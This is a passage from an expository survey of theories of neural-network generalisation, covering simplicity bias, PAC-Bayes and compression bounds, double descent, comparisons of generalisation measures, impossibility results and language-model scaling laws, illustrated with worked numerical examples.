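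For each target, the researchers trained a network on 64 randomly chosen inputs until it got all 64 labels right, and then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts. On simple targets, the networks with scale 1 made far fewer errors than those with scale 8. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex ones. For comparison, a learner that picks at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training set has an expected error of 50% on every target.

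With scale 1, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target, and with scale 8, the functions it found were usually more complex.

Most of the simple targets gave nearly all inputs the same label because of how the researchers generated them. A preference for lopsided functions might therefore explain the result just as well as a preference for simple ones. But in smaller tests on five-bit inputs, networks with scale 1 also learnt the fourth bit of the input, a simple target that is 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half.

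Networks of rectified linear units provide a partial control, because the scale of their starting weights hardly changes their prior. When Mingard and colleagues trained them with cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classification, the scale also had little effect on test error. But when they used squared error instead, large starting weights made the networks perform worse, although the prior was the same. The prior therefore does not explain all the effects of the starting weights.

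The researchers found a similar pattern with images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, tanh networks generalised worse when they had larger starting weights or more layers, both of which weaken the bias. Replacing a quarter or a half of the MNIST training labels with random ones, which makes the target more complex, narrowed the difference in generalisation between networks with smaller and larger starting weights.

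In the published *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's referees objected that nobody uses such a network on seven bits in practice. The researchers replied that a small model is easier to analyse, and that making it larger changes nothing fundamental. As evidence, they compared networks 64 units wide with networks that had 16,384 units per layer, which approximate infinitely wide ones. Both produced functions of similar complexity.

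### Why a weak preference is not enough

Even the networks with scale 8 strongly favour simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that, with random weights, the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This preference is still too weak, because complex functions so far outnumber simple ones.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the prior is instead proportional to 2^(−0.9K), a function with a K of 110 is 2⁹⁰ times less likely than one with a K of 10. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions with a K of 110, so their total probability is about 1,000 times larger. A learner with this prior will usually pick a complex function even when a simple one fits the data.

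At scale 1, random weights spread the total probability almost evenly across levels of complexity. At scale 8, they concentrate it on complex functions, and training does not overcome this bias.

Mingard and colleagues also discarded every function above a maximum complexity. When they set this limit below the target's complexity, learners typically could not fit the training data. The learner that picks at random did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and its error grew steadily as the limit rose above that. Raising the limit made little difference to networks with scale 1, because they seldom arrived at the extra functions. A preference of the right strength therefore gave much of the benefit of the best limit, without anyone having to know the target's complexity beforehand.

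By the no-free-lunch theorems, the gains on simple targets must be balanced by losses on complex ones. The losses are hard to see because about half of all functions are near the maximum complexity, so an error very slightly above 50% on each of them is enough to offset a large advantage on the few simple targets.

### Architecture or gradient descent?

P(f) describes a network before training, so it matters only if trained networks follow it. Mingard and colleagues tested this by predicting which functions training would find. A function that is wrong on k of the 128 inputs fits a random training set of 64 only if all k inputs fall outside the set, which has a probability of at most 1 in 2ᵏ. Multiplying the probability of fitting the training set by the prior predicts how often training will end at each level of complexity. The researchers approximated the probability of fitting using the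 five most accurate functions at each level.

The predictions resembled the results of gradient descent for both weight scales. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, averaged less than 0.3 between predictions and results, but was 2.26 between the results for the two scales. Gradient descent therefore behaved roughly like guess-and-check in these networks, and the prior mostly determined the results. The researchers still expect gradient descent to add useful biases, especially in large models that learn their own features.

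Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the parts of an architecture that determine the bias. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of two-dimensional inputs and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. They measured the image's complexity by how quickly it varies from point to point, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

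Networks of rectified linear units almost always produced simple images, at any depth and weight scale. With tanh, sine or Gaussian-shaped units, complexity rose sharply with both depth and weight scale. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity. So did layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. Multiplying internal values together raised complexity. Layer width had no effect, so a wide network can have many times more parameters than a narrow one and still have the same bias.

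The researchers also built a network with no preference between slow and rapid variation, whose random functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but the trained network was practically useless on new inputs. In that case, any bias gradient descent has was not enough on its own to make the network generalise.

Transformers showed similar effects. Untrained copies of GPT-2 with random weights generated fairly repetitive sequences, as Micah Goldblum and colleagues had already observed. Switching to rectified linear units made the sequences simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. Teney and colleagues worked mostly with small networks and say their results do not rule out a further bias from gradient descent.

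Direct comparisons of guess-and-check and gradient descent have given conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the two generalise about equally well, and that guess-and-check improves as networks get wider. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), a later study by Peleg and Hein found that guess-and-check generalises worse. In that study, extra width helped gradient descent but not guess-and-check, and extra depth harmed both.

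Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the amount of training data explains part of the conflict. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples with two classes, because guess-and-check soon becomes too slow with more. Another group used much larger training sets and estimated the proportions by a method from molecular simulation. They found that most weight settings with a low training error generalised about as well as or better than those from gradient descent.

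To study training sets of intermediate size, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They explored the possible weight settings with Wang–Landau, an algorithm from physics that takes a random walk, flipping a few weights at a time. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the proportion of settings that give each combination of training and test accuracy, and steers the walk towards combinations with low estimates. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true proportions.

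The researchers tested three architectures with 76,000 to 152,000 weights on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They used 30, 300 and 600 training images. Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that gradient descent's bias matters most when data is scarce, at least for small networks of this type.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random sampling can generalise even in very large networks. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D, with its weights drawn uniformly from all settings that fit the training data. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can approximate the target closely, then with high probability the error is at most of order

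wdWD/n,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The corresponding VC bound would be of order W²D²/n. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 5, the new bound is about 200 times smaller.

The proof works by counting the ways to embed the small network in the large one. In each layer of the large network, w units must reproduce the small network, so the weights leading into those units must be close to particular values. There are about wWD such weights, or 100,000 in the example. The other 99% of the weights can take almost any value, because their units have no effect on the output. A simple target therefore occupies a much larger share of the possible weight settings than a complex one. The bound still holds when some training labels are false, although it gets looser with each one.

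This bound still grows with W and D, so it does not explain why larger networks often do better. It also depends on the target, since w and d are the dimensions of a network that can express it, so the bound can be very different for two problems even with the same architecture and number of examples.

### Does simplicity explain success?

These results show that a learner with a strong preference for simple functions does well on simple targets. Explaining why networks do well on photographs or text also requires showing that the target functions for those data are simple in the same sense.

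There is some evidence that real-world data has simple structure. Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary along only about 15 dimensions. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 numbers per image, the estimate is about 35. Wilson, building on work by Goldblum and colleagues, argues that real-world data is highly compressible, and that large neural networks generalise because they combine great flexibility with a preference for compressible functions. This preference may match real data because of how researchers chose the networks' components. Teney and colleagues suggest that components such as rectified linear units became popular because researchers kept whatever worked on real data.

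Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation relies on a justification from a different theory. Classical learning theory justifies a preference for simplicity only in the sense of preferring classes with low capacity, and such a class can consist entirely of complicated functions. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of individual functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this to generalisation.

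A possible candidate is a bound that uses a prior. In the version that Mingard and colleagues give, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function f that fits all n training examples has

test error ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With 500 examples and 95% confidence, the error is at most 3.4% for a function with a prior of 2⁻²⁰ and at most 28% for one with a prior of 2⁻²⁰⁰. If simple functions have high priors, their error bounds are tighter.

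But the theorem holds for any prior chosen before seeing the data. If the prior assigns 2⁻²⁰ to a tangled function and 2⁻²⁰⁰ to a straight line, the tangled function has the better guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data have high priors, which is an assumption about the problem.

Wilson accepts that a badly chosen prior makes the bound loose, and recommends priors that favour compressible functions. Once training has found a function that fits the data and has high prior probability, the guarantee holds without any assumption that the target is simple. The bound can therefore show that a particular network generalises, but it cannot explain why a compressible function fitted the data in the first place. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider that explanation missing.

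Their second objection is that simplicity depends on the language of description. The Boolean experiment has this problem too, because the Lempel–Ziv complexity of a function depends on the order of its inputs. Shuffling the inputs could make a regular string of outputs look random without changing the function. Mingard and colleagues reply that a complicated order would take many bits to describe. This favours natural orders over contrived ones but does not single out one correct order.

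P(f) avoids this difficulty because it depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the weights. It also sometimes disagrees with Lempel–Ziv complexity. On five-bit inputs, the outputs for "the fourth bit is 1" are 0011 repeated eight times, and those for "the last two bits are equal" are 1001 repeated eight times. Both strings are highly regular. But 100 million random draws of the weights never produced the second function, and trained networks with scale 1 learnt the first function but generalised poorly on the second. P(f) was the better guide to test error here, so "simple" may be only a rough description of the functions these networks favour.

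Replacing simplicity with P(f) still leaves unexplained why real targets have high priors. Pakman and colleagues make a related point about the claim that networks generalise because good solutions fill most of the available weight space. Whether a solution is good depends on the target, so that claim cannot be a basic explanation either.

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three possible answers. The first is that the world is simple, which they find hard to defend as a general claim. The success of machine learning might be evidence for it, but using the claim to explain that success would then be circular. The second is that people make data simple through the way they select, measure and classify things, although this seems less plausible for text collected in bulk from the internet. The third is to look for separate explanations in separate domains. For example, the philosophers Robert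 Batterman and James Woodward argue that real photographs have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Such an explanation may not involve simplicity at all, and it would not cover the tasks on which a simplicity bias makes a learner worse.

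## Measures computed from the trained model

Unlike parameter count and VC dimension, a measure computed after training can depend on the target function, because the trained weights do. Researchers have proposed dozens of such measures. Some are meant to explain why very large models can have low test error, and others give a guaranteed upper limit on that error.

### Double descent

In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported experiments in which test error fell, rose and then fell again as they added parameters to a model, a pattern they called double descent. The error peaked near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. They argued that the U-shaped curve long drawn in textbooks, in which test error falls and then rises as the model begins to fit noise, is only the first part of this longer curve.

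Linear regression shows how such a peak can arise. With n examples, p coefficients and independent Gaussian features, noise of variance s² adds s²p/(n − p − 1) to the test error when p is below n − 1. For 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, the added error rises from about 1 at p = 50 to 10 at p = 90 and 98 at p = 98. Once p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The noise then adds s²n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. In the same example, the added error falls from about 11 at p = 110 to 1 at p = 200 and 0.11 at p = 1,000, because with more features, smaller coefficients can fit the same noise.

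These figures cover only the noise. Whether total test error falls again also depends on how well the extra features suit the target function.

### Two ways of adding parameters

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) repeated the 2019 experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression. In each case, they found that the parameter count grows one way up to the peak in test error and a different way after it.

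A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average training output in each leaf. The tree experiment first raises the parameter count by adding leaves to a single tree. Once further splits would achieve nothing, it raises the count by averaging more full-sized trees. Curth and colleagues varied the two separately on MNIST. With a fixed number of trees, adding leaves made the error fall steadily, or fall and then rise. Adding trees while keeping the number of leaves fixed only lowered the error. The double descent curve appeared when they joined the two, and they could move or remove its peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

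Boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the trees before it. Here, the count first grows with the number of trees in the sequence, then with the number of separate sequences the model averages. The results were similar.

In linear regression, an extra feature adds a coefficient, but with the minimum-norm solution it may not add another number for the training outputs to determine. Suppose the only training example has features 3 and 4 and output 5. Any coefficients with 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 5 fit it, including 1 and 0.5, but the minimum-norm solution is 0.6 and 0.8. These are in the same proportion as the features, so the input fixes the direction of the coefficients and the output determines only their overall size. A third feature would change the direction, but the output would still determine only the size.

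Curth and colleagues prove more generally that when p exceeds n, the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as a two-step procedure that first finds n directions using the inputs alone, then fits n coefficients by ordinary least squares. Adding features beyond that point improves the choice of directions, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n.

Experiments that varied one quantity at a time separated the two effects. Adding features while the number of directions stayed fixed lowered test error without a peak, whereas adding directions with the number of extra features fixed produced the usual U-shape. Switching between adding features and adding directions could produce several peaks, as well as a second descent in models that never fitted the training data perfectly.

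### Counting the parameters a model uses

To compare such models on one scale, Curth and colleagues count effective parameters. All the methods they study predict with a weighted sum of the training outputs,

f̂(x) = s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ,

and they define the effective number of parameters as

n × the average of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)²,

where the average covers whichever inputs x are of interest. On the training inputs, an ordinary regression with p coefficients, where p is below n, has exactly p effective parameters.

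For a method that averages the outputs of the k nearest training examples, k of the weights are 1/k and the rest are zero. The squares of the weights add up to 1/k, so the effective number of parameters is n/k, where n is the number of training examples. With 100 examples, it is 100 for one neighbour and 20 for five.

The same calculation shows why averaging trees can help. If every leaf contains one training example, a single tree copies one training output for each new input, so it has n effective parameters. If ten such trees copy ten different outputs and the model averages them, the effective number falls to n/10, although the raw parameter count is ten times larger. On the training inputs, every tree returns the correct output and the effective number stays at n, so a useful count has to be computed on new inputs.

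When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters, measured on new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped. They deliberately left out deep networks, where double descent has attracted the most attention.

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that such measures are, in effect, defined through the generalisation error they are meant to explain. In the regression example, if each output has independent noise of variance s², the noise in a prediction has variance s² times the sum of squared weights. The effective number of parameters on new inputs is therefore the noise part of the test error multiplied by n/s². The regression with 90 coefficients and 100 examples has 1,000 effective parameters on new inputs, while the one with 1,000 coefficients has only 11. This number is informative about the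 noise, but it would be surprising if it did not follow the peak in test error.

In linear regression, the weights sᵢ(x) depend only on the inputs, so the effective number is the same whether the outputs follow a pattern or are random. In trees, the outputs affect where the splits go, so the effective number can change with the outputs.

Allerbo and Schön propose a different measure, based on how similar a model's features are for different inputs. It is 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two inputs. The measure is 0 if all inputs have the same features, because the model can then express only a constant. It is 1 if the feature vectors are at right angles, because the prediction for one input then does not constrain the prediction for another. This avoids the circularity, but for a model with fixed features the measure again depends only on the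 inputs.

### A PAC-Bayes bound, step by step

Other measures come with a guarantee. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the bound based on P(f), the prior probability of a function, to networks whose weights can take any value. Any single setting of these weights has zero probability, so the bound applies to a distribution over settings around the trained one. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) gives a common version.

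1. Before seeing the data, choose a prior distribution P over the weights, such as a bell curve centred on zero for each weight.
2. Train the network.
3. Form a second distribution, Q, by adding random noise to each trained weight.
4. Measure the average training error of networks drawn from Q.
5. Calculate KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the prior.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the average test error of networks drawn from Q is then at most

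their average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n].

The divergence is a sum with one term for each weight. If a trained weight is w, its noise has standard deviation σ, and the prior has standard deviation τ, the term is

½[(w² + σ²)/τ² − 1 − ln(σ²/τ²)].

For w = 1 and τ = 1, this is 2.3 when σ is 0.1 and 0.8 when σ is 0.5. A network that still classifies well with noisier weights therefore gets a better bound. This connects these bounds to sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly.

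For a large network, the total divergence is usually too high for the bound to be informative. With 50,000 examples and a million weights at 2.3 each, the square root is about 4.8, or 480 percentage points. The divergence would have to fall to about 6,250, or 0.006 per weight, to bring this down to 25 points. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained informative bounds for neural networks by searching for a Q that makes the bound small.

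The prior matters as much as the noise. If P were a narrow bell curve centred on the weights that training later found, the divergence could be zero. But the prior cannot depend on the training data. Like the bound based on P(f), this bound is therefore tight only if the prior happens to suit the problem.

Compression bounds use a prior based on description length. If a code chosen in advance can describe the compressed network in K bits, the prior can assign that network probability 2⁻ᴷ, and K ln 2 replaces the divergence. For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits, the square-root term is about 26 percentage points with 50,000 examples. The guarantee applies to the compressed network, which may make more mistakes than the original.

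In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) examined the tightest bounds of this type, published by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues in 2022. They found that most of the bound came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and rose towards its test error as the training set grew. The divergence hardly changed with the amount of data on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. A large network can often fit its training set almost perfectly, so a bound made up mainly of training error reflects how much the compression damaged the network. The bound is still valid, but it does little to explain why the original network generalises.

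### Ranking networks by their measures

A measure can be useful without a tight guarantee if it correctly ranks trained networks by their generalisation gap. In the best-known comparison, published in 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. They compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting, such as the learning rate. A pair counts as +1 if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap, −1 if it has the smaller gap and 0 if there is a tie. The measure's score is the average over the pairs, so a score of 0.4 without ties means the measure put 70% of them in the right order.

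Measures based on PAC-Bayes bounds and sharpness were among the better ones, while many norms were less reliable. But *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two measures combining sharpness with a norm of the weights scored only 0.360 and 0.398. A second comparison in 2020, by Dziugaite and colleagues, showed that a measure can look reliable under some experimental conditions and fail under others.

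Zhang and Louis tested how much such measures, including the path norm, change when the network's performance does not. The path norm is calculated by multiplying the weights along each path from an input to an output, squaring each product, adding the squares and taking the square root of the total. Doubling the weights into a rectified linear unit and halving those out of it leaves the path norm unchanged, which makes it a better candidate than the size of the weights.

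The researchers trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST using training sets of different sizes. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another common training algorithm, at the same learning rate, the path norm moved up and down around 0.1. When they reduced Adam's learning rate to a tenth, the path norm was between 100,000 and a million on small training sets and about 10,000 times smaller on larger ones. Test error barely changed between these set-ups.

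A PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the training settings, but it took almost the same values on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were clearly different. Zhang and Louis also calculated how much each measure varies among networks with nearly the same test error. Measures based on parameter count did best, with almost no variation. They are stable because changing the learning rate does not change the number of parameters, but this stability does not help distinguish an easy target from a hard one.

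In Zhang and Louis's tests, the bound that tracked the datasets best uses P(S), the probability that random weights fit the training set. On two-class versions of the three datasets, the bound was close to the test error and ranked the datasets correctly. It depends on the labels but not on the training algorithm. Zhang and Louis estimate P(S) with a Gaussian process, so the bound also leaves out any benefit a network gets from learning its own features.

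### Sharpness and complexity together

Cheng and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had lost information by combining sharpness and complexity in a single formula. They kept the two separate and tested whether a network with both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another also had a smaller gap between training and test loss. They counted how often it did not, using all 16 pairings of four sharpness measures with four complexity measures.

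The accuracy of the prediction depended heavily on the size of the change to the weights. For ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, with the norm of the weights as the complexity measure, the prediction was wrong for 49.5% of comparable pairs when the researchers measured sharpness as the curvature for tiny changes. It was wrong for 3.4% when they changed each weight by a random amount, typically half its own size.

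The most dependable complexity measure was the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. When the researchers pooled six collections of networks, covering several architectures and datasets, this measure and large-scale sharpness were wrong for less than 3% of comparable pairs, compared with about 30% for the norm of the weights. These results are much better than the 2020 scores suggested, and they show that measures of a trained network can reflect differences between problems. The link with output size may be partly arithmetic, since larger outputs make each confident mistake add more to the test loss.

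The approach makes no prediction when one network is sharper and the other more complex. It also failed for one type of network, a WideResNet without batch normalisation, where even the best of the 16 pairs of measures was wrong for 27.7% of comparable pairs of networks.

### When the inputs change

Nakai and colleagues tested whether measures that predict generalisation on ordinary test images also predict it under covariate shift. They trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean images, corrupted images and sequences of slightly altered images. The scores below use the same scale as the 2020 comparison. A positive score means that a higher value of the measure goes with a larger gap between training and test accuracy.

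| Measure | Clean images | Corrupted images | Altered sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.017 | −0.060 | −0.071 |
| Path norm (approximated) | 0.138 | −0.017 | −0.058 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input | −0.032 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| Sharpness | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.292 |

Parameter count was close to useless as a predictor of the generalisation gap, partly because only one of the three architectures, Network in Network, came in different sizes. Parameter count scored −0.051, −0.179 and −0.212 in that architecture, so larger networks tended to have slightly smaller gaps, the opposite of the pattern that would justify a penalty on size. Even within this architecture, many comparisons were between networks of equal size, which count as zero in the scores.

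Sharpness did better on average, but for Network in Network its score was −0.040 on clean images and 0.306 on corrupted images. A measure can therefore rank networks well under one set of conditions and be uninformative under another, even though the labels and the task are the same.

Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to pick one network from a group, aiming for a small gap on the changed images. They scored each pick from 0 for the best network in the group to 1 for the worst. Picks made with a version of sharpness, the best measure, averaged 0.132, compared with 0.178 for picks based on accuracy on ordinary held-out images and 0.394 for random picks. The uncertainty ranges for sharpness and held-out accuracy overlap, so sharpness had no clear advantage over the simpler test.

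### Riemannian dimension

In May 2026, Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a measure that starts from what happens inside the trained network. Each layer turns every training example into a list of numbers, its features. These features often vary along only a few directions, even in a very wide layer, and the number of directions that matter is their effective rank. The Riemannian dimension is roughly the sum, over all layers, of the layer's input width plus its output width, multiplied by the effective rank of the features entering it. Li and Xu prove that the generalisation gap is at most of order

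√(Riemannian dimension / n).

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. If the features entering it have an effective rank of 12, which is typical of the later layers in the widest network they trained, the layer contributes about 98,000 to the measure, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Unlike the parameter count, this measure can fall as a network grows.

| Network | Parameters | VC dimension bound | Riemannian dimension | Generalisation gap |
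|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 64 (MNIST) | 6.0 million | 930 million | 64 million | 2.1 points |
| Fully connected, width 4,096 (MNIST) | 115 million | 21 billion | 48 million | 2.1 points |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 0.27 million | 67 million | 8.8 million | 7.5 points |
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10) | 1.7 million | 2.7 billion | 2.6 million | 5.8 points |

On CIFAR-10, the measure and the gap both fell overall as the networks got deeper, although the measure rose between ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 and the gap rose slightly between ResNet-44 and ResNet-56. On MNIST, the measure fell by a quarter but the gap showed no clear trend. The values are still far too large to give a useful guarantee. For ResNet-110 and 50,000 images, the square root is about 7, or 700 percentage points, before any constant factors. The Riemannian dimension is also larger than the network's parameter count.

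The theory behind the measure also uses a prior, because the general form of the bound depends on how much prior probability lies close to the trained function. The main theorem involves features of new inputs as well as those in the training set, so computing the measure from the training data alone requires an extra condition. Li and Xu leave open the question of when that condition holds.

### A limit on what any such measure can do

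Better measures may yet appear, but *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how accurately any method can estimate test error from the training set and the trained function. If the hypothesis class has a large VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, no such method can be accurate to within about 1/8 for all learners and all targets.

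The eight three-bit inputs show why. Take the class of all 256 functions, so that d is 8, and suppose a learner has seen four labels, all of which match majority. The learner returns majority. There are two ways this could have come about:

- The target is majority, and the learner is one that always returns majority when it fits. The test error is 0%.
- The target is any of the 16 functions that fit the four labels, and the learner made an arbitrary choice among them. On average, it gets two of the four unseen inputs wrong, for a test error of 25%.

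The training set and the trained function are the same in both cases, so the estimate must be the same. The best compromise is 12.5%, which is wrong by 12.5 percentage points in either case. In general, the error is about (d − n)/4d, which approaches 1/4 when the VC dimension d is much larger than the sample size n.

Gastpar and colleagues consider two families of combinations of learner and target, which correspond to the two cases above. They show that every estimate fails on 49% or more of the combinations in at least one family, so the theorem does not depend on a few unusual cases.

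An estimate could be more accurate if it also used a full description of the learner. For example, if a learner ignores the data and always returns the same function, its training error is a good estimate of its test error. But such a learner learns nothing, and Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a learner does well on certain families of targets, no estimate of its test error can be accurate for all targets in the larger class.

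Suppose the target is a parity function of three bits, and the learner prefers functions that use only the first two. Trained on 100 and 010, both labelled 1, it returns the XOR of the first two bits. Its test error is 0% if the target is that function, but 50% if the target is the XOR of all three bits, which fits the same two examples but differs whenever the third bit is 1. The learner behaves the same way in both cases, so even an estimate based on exact knowledge of how it works must be wrong by at least 25 points for one of the two targets. Gastpar and colleagues show that, for a broad group of deterministic learners with this kind of preference, every estimate is off by at least 25 points on some parity target for at least 32% of samples of six or more examples.

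Gastpar and colleagues stress that the theorem's implications for existing measures are open to debate. The theorem does not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset, and it is often easy to check by experiment whether one is. Some bounds may fall outside the theorem's definitions, and one could argue that a bound need not be tight for every learner and target. The theorem gives equal weight to all labellings of the shattered inputs, as the no-free-lunch theorems do, whereas real targets are far from evenly spread. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating which targets or learners a bound is meant for. Such an assumption is information about the problem that the training set and the trained model cannot fully supply.

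Held-out labelled examples avoid the difficulty because they provide new information about the target. They would also make it simpler to compare learners across a task distribution Q. Sharpness, norms and PAC-Bayes bounds each describe one fitted model on one dataset, so using them to compare two learners would mean drawing targets from Q, training both learners on each target and averaging the results. With those models already trained, one could measure their test errors directly on held-out examples.

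## When size does predict performance

Developers often use scaling laws to predict a large language model's performance from its size before they train it. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) describes these laws as predictable power-law declines in test error as data or parameters increase. They are the strongest evidence that parameter count measures something about generalisation.

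A language model's loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. Loss on text outside the training data is a form of test error.

The most common scaling law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from fitting the formula to models that researchers have already trained. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. They correspond roughly to approximation error and estimation error.

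Jared Kaplan and colleagues made such laws well known in 2020. As Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, summarise their findings, the loss of a Transformer falls as a power law in model size, data and computation, while its depth and width make little difference. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula above and obtained

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

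For 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.16 and 0.28, which add up to a loss of 2.13. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss to 2.10, and doubling the data instead lowers it to 2.08. With 200 billion tokens, adding parameters can't bring the loss below 1.97. These constants are uncertain even for the models they were fitted to. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the results in 2024, they estimated the exponent for data at about 0.37.

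A single parameter count N is not enough to predict the performance of a mixture-of-experts model, because its total and active parameter counts differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues identified five quantities in 2025 that govern the performance of these models: the amount of data, the total size, the active size, the number of active experts and the proportion of experts that all tokens share.

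### Predicting the loss of a larger model

Results from Tay and colleagues make it possible to test a prediction. They trained standard Transformers of five sizes on the same collection of web text, with the same vocabulary, optimiser and number of training steps. Because the amount of data was the same, the third term of the law is a constant that merges with E. Three constants remain, and the three smallest models determine them:

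L = 1.34 + 3.27/N^0.383,

with N in millions.

| Transformer | Parameters | Loss from the formula | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (used in the fit) | 16 million | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Small (used in the fit) | 60 million | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Base (used in the fit) | 223 million | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Large | 738 million | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| XL | 2.9 billion | 1.49 | 1.49 |

The largest model has 13 times as many parameters as any model in the fit, and the prediction is correct to two decimal places.

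Besides N, the formula behind this prediction needs the numbers 1.34, 3.27 and 0.383, which describe how one architecture learns from one collection of text under one training procedure. The collection also fixes the task distribution Q, because each kind of text makes up a set share of the collection. With everything else held constant, only size can change the loss.

### The same size in a different architecture

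Tay and colleagues trained nine other architectures in the same way. Some are variants of the Transformer, such as Performer, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation, and Funnel, which shortens the sequence as it passes through the layers. Others replace attention with convolutions or, in MLP-Mixer, with a learned mixing of tokens. After the first stage of training, they trained every model further on language tasks, including GLUE, a set of tests that includes recognising paraphrases, and SQuAD, a set of questions about passages.

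Six of the architectures have a version with about 740 million parameters, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.60:

| Architecture | Parameters | Loss | GLUE score | SQuAD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with gated units | 748 million | 1.56 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Standard Transformer | 738 million | 1.61 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer | 739 million | 1.69 | 79.8 | 83.8 |
| MLP-Mixer | 739 million | 1.73 | 52.2 | 60.9 |
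| Lightweight convolution | 741 million | 1.76 | 76.8 | 76.3 |
| Performer | 739 million | 2.16 | 62.4 | 30.8 |

The Performer has a higher loss than a standard Transformer with 60 million parameters. The table also shows that a lower loss does not guarantee better results on other tasks. MLP-Mixer predicts text slightly better than the convolutional model but scores almost 25 points lower on GLUE.

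These architectures also improve at different rates as they grow, so their ranking depends on model size. Going from the base to the large size, which more than triples the number of parameters, lowers the standard Transformer's loss by 8.4% but the Performer's by only 2.7%. On GLUE, the Funnel Transformer beats lightweight convolution by 12 points at the tiny size, loses by 2 at the small size and wins again at the base size. MLP-Mixer beats the Performer by 8 points at the small size but loses by 10 at the large size.

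One architecture, ALBERT, scored worse on benchmarks as it grew. When it went from 15 to 34 million parameters, its GLUE score dropped from 73.7 to 62.9 and its SQuAD score from 77.1 to 27.3, even though its loss fell from 2.36 to 2.20. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, and in this version the two halves of the network share them too, which the researchers think may partly explain the result.

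The largest model in the study was a Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts with 29.6 billion parameters. It did slightly worse on both loss and GLUE than the standard Transformer with 738 million parameters. Tay and colleagues caution against concluding much from this, because the way they enlarged the Switch Transformer was far from ideal. But that reason implies that the effect of extra parameters depends on where they are added.

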